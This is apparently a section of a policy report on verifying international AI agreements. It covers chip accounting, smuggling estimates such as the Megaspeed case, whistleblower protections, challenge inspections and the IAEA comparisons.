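A tip can be useful without being very reliable. In the example, a random visit has a 1 percent chance of finding a hidden site. If one tip in ten is right, each visit prompted by a tip has a 10 percent chance, and inspectors need only 29 visits for a 95 percent chance of finding a site. This assumes that the tips are independent. Several tips from one group may repeat the same mistake, as the NCRI's claims about tunnels may have done.

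## Finding hidden computing through chip records, people and inspections

Sales of AI chips leave records, and most states that wanted to hide a data centre would have to buy the chips abroad. The people who build, supply and run the site also know something about it. Neither kind of evidence depends on seeing the building, so both could help when a state is hiding a small site from other states, which is where satellites and electricity records are weakest.

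### Counting chips from the factory

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority, that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds a machine essential to producing them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of factories that matter at fewer than 20. Chip accounting would use these bottlenecks to keep track of the chips:

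1. Inspectors count chips at the factory and follow them through testing, packaging and assembly into servers.
2. States report every later move. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice, and an international technical body has to approve the move.
3. Each state submits a register of its chips, with their locations, types and serial numbers. The draft allows 120 days for the first register and requires an update at least every 90 days.
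4. Inspectors compare the registers with the factory counts and sales records, and look for a shortfall:

missing = made − located − destroyed

Under the draft, a broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies that it has been destroyed. An owner therefore could not explain missing chips by saying they had been scrapped, as Iran first said of the centrifuges from Kalaye Electric.

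The IAEA cannot do this subtraction for Iran's centrifuges, because Iran made them itself and cut off monitoring of its workshops. A country that imports its chips does not control the first number in the subtraction. Iran was in a similar position in the early years of its enrichment programme, when it bought centrifuge parts from A. Q. Khan's network.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests tracing random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, so inspectors would not have to check every chip. Suppose a state has registered 2 million chips and secretly moved 20,000 of them, enough to perform 10²⁷ calculations in two years on Parshall's assumptions. One registered chip in a hundred is missing from its stated place. The chance that n random checks detect no missing chips is about 0.99ⁿ, so 299 checks would give inspectors a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one.

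That is about as many checks as the 260 visits needed to find one of ten hidden sites among 1,000 suspects. But inspectors could check many chips in one building, and the hidden site would not have to be on a list of suspects. The shortfall would give inspectors a last recorded owner to question, but not the site's address.

Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that tracking chips is more promising than searching for secret data centres, mainly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Instead of one site with 100,000 chips, a state could use 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Even if this cost 30 percent more, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, and satellite searches only start to work well at 10. The chips would still appear in the factory's count,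 however widely the state scattered them. They recommend watching data centres as well, which seems right, since finding that chips are unaccounted for is much more useful when there are suspicious buildings that might hold them.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, shows roughly how the method works. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The remaining 50,000 have the computing speed of about 111,000 H100s. On 8 December 2026 the US Justice Department unsealed an indictment alleging that a Chinese electronics executive working on Megaspeed's behalf had conspired to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China (PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026)).

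Long before the indictment, the subtraction suggested that something was wrong, but it could not show where the processors had gone. Epoch's estimate allows for the possibility that none reached China.

### Chips already sold, smuggled or rented

Nobody kept such a register for the chips now in use. Epoch AI put the world's total at about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Scher and colleagues propose reconstructing a register from several years of sales data held by chip designers, distributors and server makers. They would start with the largest clusters. They would find those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. Finding the smallest would take up to two years.

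The 20,000 chips in the example are 0.1 percent of the world total, and a record that investigators piece together years after the sales is unlikely to be that accurate. Chips missing from the record would matter less as they aged, since most chips stay in use for only a few years. But Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls to a third each year, so a hidden chip becomes more useful for a while as it ages.

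Smuggling widens the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world total and would fill 33 hidden sites of 20,000 H100-equivalents each.

Epoch reached this estimate in two ways. The first adds up publicly alleged cases, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each one sells, giving a median of about 700,000.

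The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because some of the same chips may appear on both sides, and Epoch's assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered draws partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch's figure for that year is 169,000, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

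Investigators can also compare two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs offices can classify the same goods differently.

In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over an alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. In another case, a California company owner faces charges of helping to smuggle more than $300 million of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). An inspector who only counts boxes could miss fake documents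 and dummy equipment, so a register would need serial numbers that are hard to copy.

Servers around the world could also locate a chip by sending it signals and timing its replies, because a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and a government would have far greater resources.

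The companies that hold the records have their own interests. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", which CyberScoop contrasts with the later prosecutions. Chinese inspectors would have another reason for doubt, because they would depend on an American company to say how many chips were in the United States.

A state that makes its own chips is in much the same position as Iran, which made its own centrifuges. China is the main example. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. But Scher and colleagues point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of untracked chips, not their share of the total.

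An advanced chip factory is much harder to hide than a centrifuge workshop, so the draft agreement puts inspectors in the factories and halts production anywhere they cannot monitor it. That would cover future production, but inspectors would depend on the state's own records for the number of chips made before they arrived.

An accurate chip register can still miss remote use, because a developer in one country can rent chips in another without moving them. Epoch leaves this out of its smuggling estimate, since US rules generally permitted it when Epoch wrote in April 2026. ChinaTalk includes it, and puts the computing capacity available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, mostly from domestic companies and remote access. Centrifuges can't be used remotely in this way, since a state has to ship uranium to the plant and bring it back. Inspectors would need to know who was renting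 the chips as well as where they were, and would need help from the countries hosting the data centres.

### What staff, builders and suppliers could reveal

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts the people credited in the papers for three AI models released in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287, Meta's Llama 3 had 529 and Google's Gemini had 1,254. The lists probably leave out many others who would know something, such as construction workers, maintenance staff and suppliers' employees.

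The chance that a large project's secret gets out depends on how many people know it and how likely each is to reveal it. If each of N people has an independent chance p of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 287 people and a 1 percent chance each, that is 94 percent. It falls to 26 percent if only 30 people know, or to 25 percent if 287 people know but each has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it.

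A government would try to reduce both numbers by choosing a small, loyal staff and watching them closely. Iran reportedly told very few officials about Fordow. AI may also let a project run with fewer people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the idea of training AI systems that work as engineers to report violations, but notes that the project's human leaders could remove this behaviour or never include it.

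Outsiders who know very little can still help inspectors. A builder who doesn't know what a hall is for can give them its address, and a supplier who doesn't know where the cooling units will end up can tell them what to look for. The NCRI was vague about the purpose of the plant at Natanz, but its directions led others there.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would protect employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report violations, as well as their families. States could not dismiss, prosecute or jail them for reporting, and any confidentiality clause in their contracts would be void. Other states would offer them asylum, travel documents and help leaving. Mistreating a whistleblower would itself violate the agreement.

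*Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds two practical measures. Employees could see, in confidence, some of what their employer had told inspectors, because they can't report a false declaration without knowing what it says. They could also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder to identify a whistleblower.

These are better protections than nuclear sources have had. Scher and colleagues note that nothing in the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the IAEA's safeguards shields an informant from his own government. But a whistleblower would have to trust the state he has accused to honour these protections. It could charge him with spying or corruption rather than for whistleblowing, and asylum helps only those who leave the country. Iran hanged Alireza Akbari, Britain's reported source on Fordow, about fifteen years after the leak. Many people who know about a secret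 project would reasonably stay quiet.

Interviews depend less on people coming forward. The draft lets American and Chinese officials question researchers who have worked in restricted fields and track where they work, so officials would notice if a group of specialists suddenly left their usual jobs. But the researcher's home government may supervise the interview to prevent misconduct, and few people would expose a secret project with their own government in the room. Interviewers might still notice when several accounts don't match.

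### Reporting rules and the right to inspect

The draft agreement ties reporting to what goes into a building, as did the old Code 3.1, which let Iran build Natanz without declaring it. A state must declare any facility with more than 16 H100-equivalents and give 14 days' notice before it moves chips there, much less than the 180 days that proved inadequate for Natanz. A state would apparently not have to report an empty data centre, even one with its own substation and cooling towers. An AI agreement would do better to require a report when a state decides to build, approves a large power connection or orders the chips, whichever comes first.

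The draft deals better with two other weaknesses of Code 3.1. It forbids states from splitting up a cluster or rotating chips between sites to stay below the limit. It also lets the head of the technical body change the limit immediately in an emergency. The change lasts 30 days unless the United States and China both agree to keep it. The IAEA, by contrast, could not change Code 3.1 for Iran without Iran's consent.

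An attacker could use a register of chip locations as a list of targets. The draft allows states, as a last resort, to use cyberattacks or military force against AI hardware, and Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to disable. After the attacks on Iran's declared sites in 2025, a government might hide some of its chips to protect them, even if it had no plan to break the agreement.

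For suspect sites the draft provides challenge inspections, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime inspectors may watch it and search vehicles as they leave. There are two serious limits:

- An inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory.
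- Each state has to accept at most 20 inspections a year. At that rate, the 260 random visits in the earlier example would take 13 years. The 29 visits based on tips that are right one time in ten would take about a year and a half.

The first limit could make the procedure useless in the case that matters most. A better rule would let an inspection go ahead unless a large majority voted against it. The second limit is reasonable if the tips are good.

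The draft creates a division to collect intelligence from member states and reports from whistleblowers, with a promise to protect its sources. But another clause requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. If a third country reported a hidden site in China, the Chinese government would apparently receive the report and might work out who had supplied it. Intelligence services would be unlikely to share much on those terms. In 2009, the IAEA could tell Iran that member states' information on Fordow matched its inspectors' findings, without having to hand over the original reports.

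The technical body would also need its own analysts, satellite images and inspectors to check what governments told it. Without them, it could only pass on one government's accusations against another.

### Six layers and a whole-state evaluation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence even if the others fail:

- Security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do or stop them from running without permission.
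- Devices that intercept a sample of the data passing between chips.
- Sensors that measure power use and similar signals, combined with re-running parts of the declared work to see whether the results match.
- Whistleblower programmes.
- Interviews with staff.
- National intelligence.

The proposal's layers are not all independent ways of finding a hidden site. Inspectors can attach data taps and sensors only to chips they can reach, so the second and third layers depend on chip accounting, or on locks built into the servers, to deal with hidden clusters. Locks inside the chips would work anywhere, but most existing chips don't have them. A small, loyal and closely watched staff could defeat all three of the layers that rely on people at once. The proposal treats satellite images and searches for undeclared sites only as supplements.

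Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be for checking on another state. The table shows some of their ratings by the size of the hidden cluster, in H100-equivalents.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply records | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Inspections | Very | Very | Very | Very | Somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft | Very | Very | Somewhat | No rating | No rating |
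| Electricity monitoring | Very | Very | No rating | No rating | No rating |
| Whistleblowers | Very | Very | Very | Very | Very |
| Interviews and human intelligence | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |

These ratings are untested judgments, and the top row looks optimistic. The same work rates supply records as only "somewhat useful" to a government looking for clusters of 100 or fewer on its own territory. That government could see all the records, while foreign inspectors might see only samples. The ratings still support the main argument for using chip records and people, which is that they remain useful at cluster sizes where satellites and power meters do not.

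The IAEA already combines such different kinds of evidence when it evaluates each state as a whole, about once a year. It compares the state's declarations, inspectors' findings, and information from open sources and other governments. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools used in these evaluations.

She considers a shared database of public information the easiest to build. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day and labels them automatically, and analysts then correct the labels. Researchers could set one up for AI without government permission. She considers voluntary reports by AI companies the next easiest step. Detailed hardware inventories would be hard to introduce, in her view, because no central body has the power to demand them.

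Chip accounting needs those inventories, so the easy tools would not close the main gap, but they would still be worth having early. Kalaye Electric became a serious problem for Iran when several separate findings did not fit Iran's account. Similarly, a body that had collected public information for years would notice sooner if a state's new chip register did not fit what was already known.

### Computers leave no dust

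Uranium particles survived months of rebuilding at Kalaye Electric, but a data centre leaves no comparable trace. If a state removed the chips before inspectors arrived, the cooling equipment and cables might show that computers had been there, but not what they had calculated. The trained model is a file that someone can copy and take elsewhere. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that discovering a forbidden training run after the model has been copied provides information too late for it to serve as a warning.

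Chips can change use even faster than an enrichment plant. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100s could pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in less than three hours, long before a challenge inspection with 24 hours' notice could begin. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would need about 12 days.

Proposals for declared sites usually have inspectors create the trace that computers do not leave by themselves. Chips or attached devices could keep records that are hard to alter, and inspectors could re-run random pieces of the work. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can run finished models but cannot easily train a large one together. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort.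 They also concluded that the state under inspection would have to cooperate, because spying and satellites alone reveal too little about what chips are calculating.

None of this produces evidence at an undeclared site, where inspectors would have to rely on missing chips and information from people. This is another reason to make any undeclared cluster a violation in itself.

Daley argues that cooperation can also expose secrets, because the records needed to check a training run can reveal how a laboratory works, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. As analysis improves, a rival can learn more from the same data. A state that fears spying will therefore offer less access, which increases the other side's doubts and leads it to ask for more. Daley proposes designing each measurement to reveal only whether the state is complying, and letting that state check what inspectors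 have collected and kept. He acknowledges that nobody has shown this can work against a hostile government.

He also thinks states should aim to detect serious cheating early enough to respond, but not expect proof that nobody is cheating. How much doubt to accept is a political decision. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement could similarly leave out clusters too small to find.
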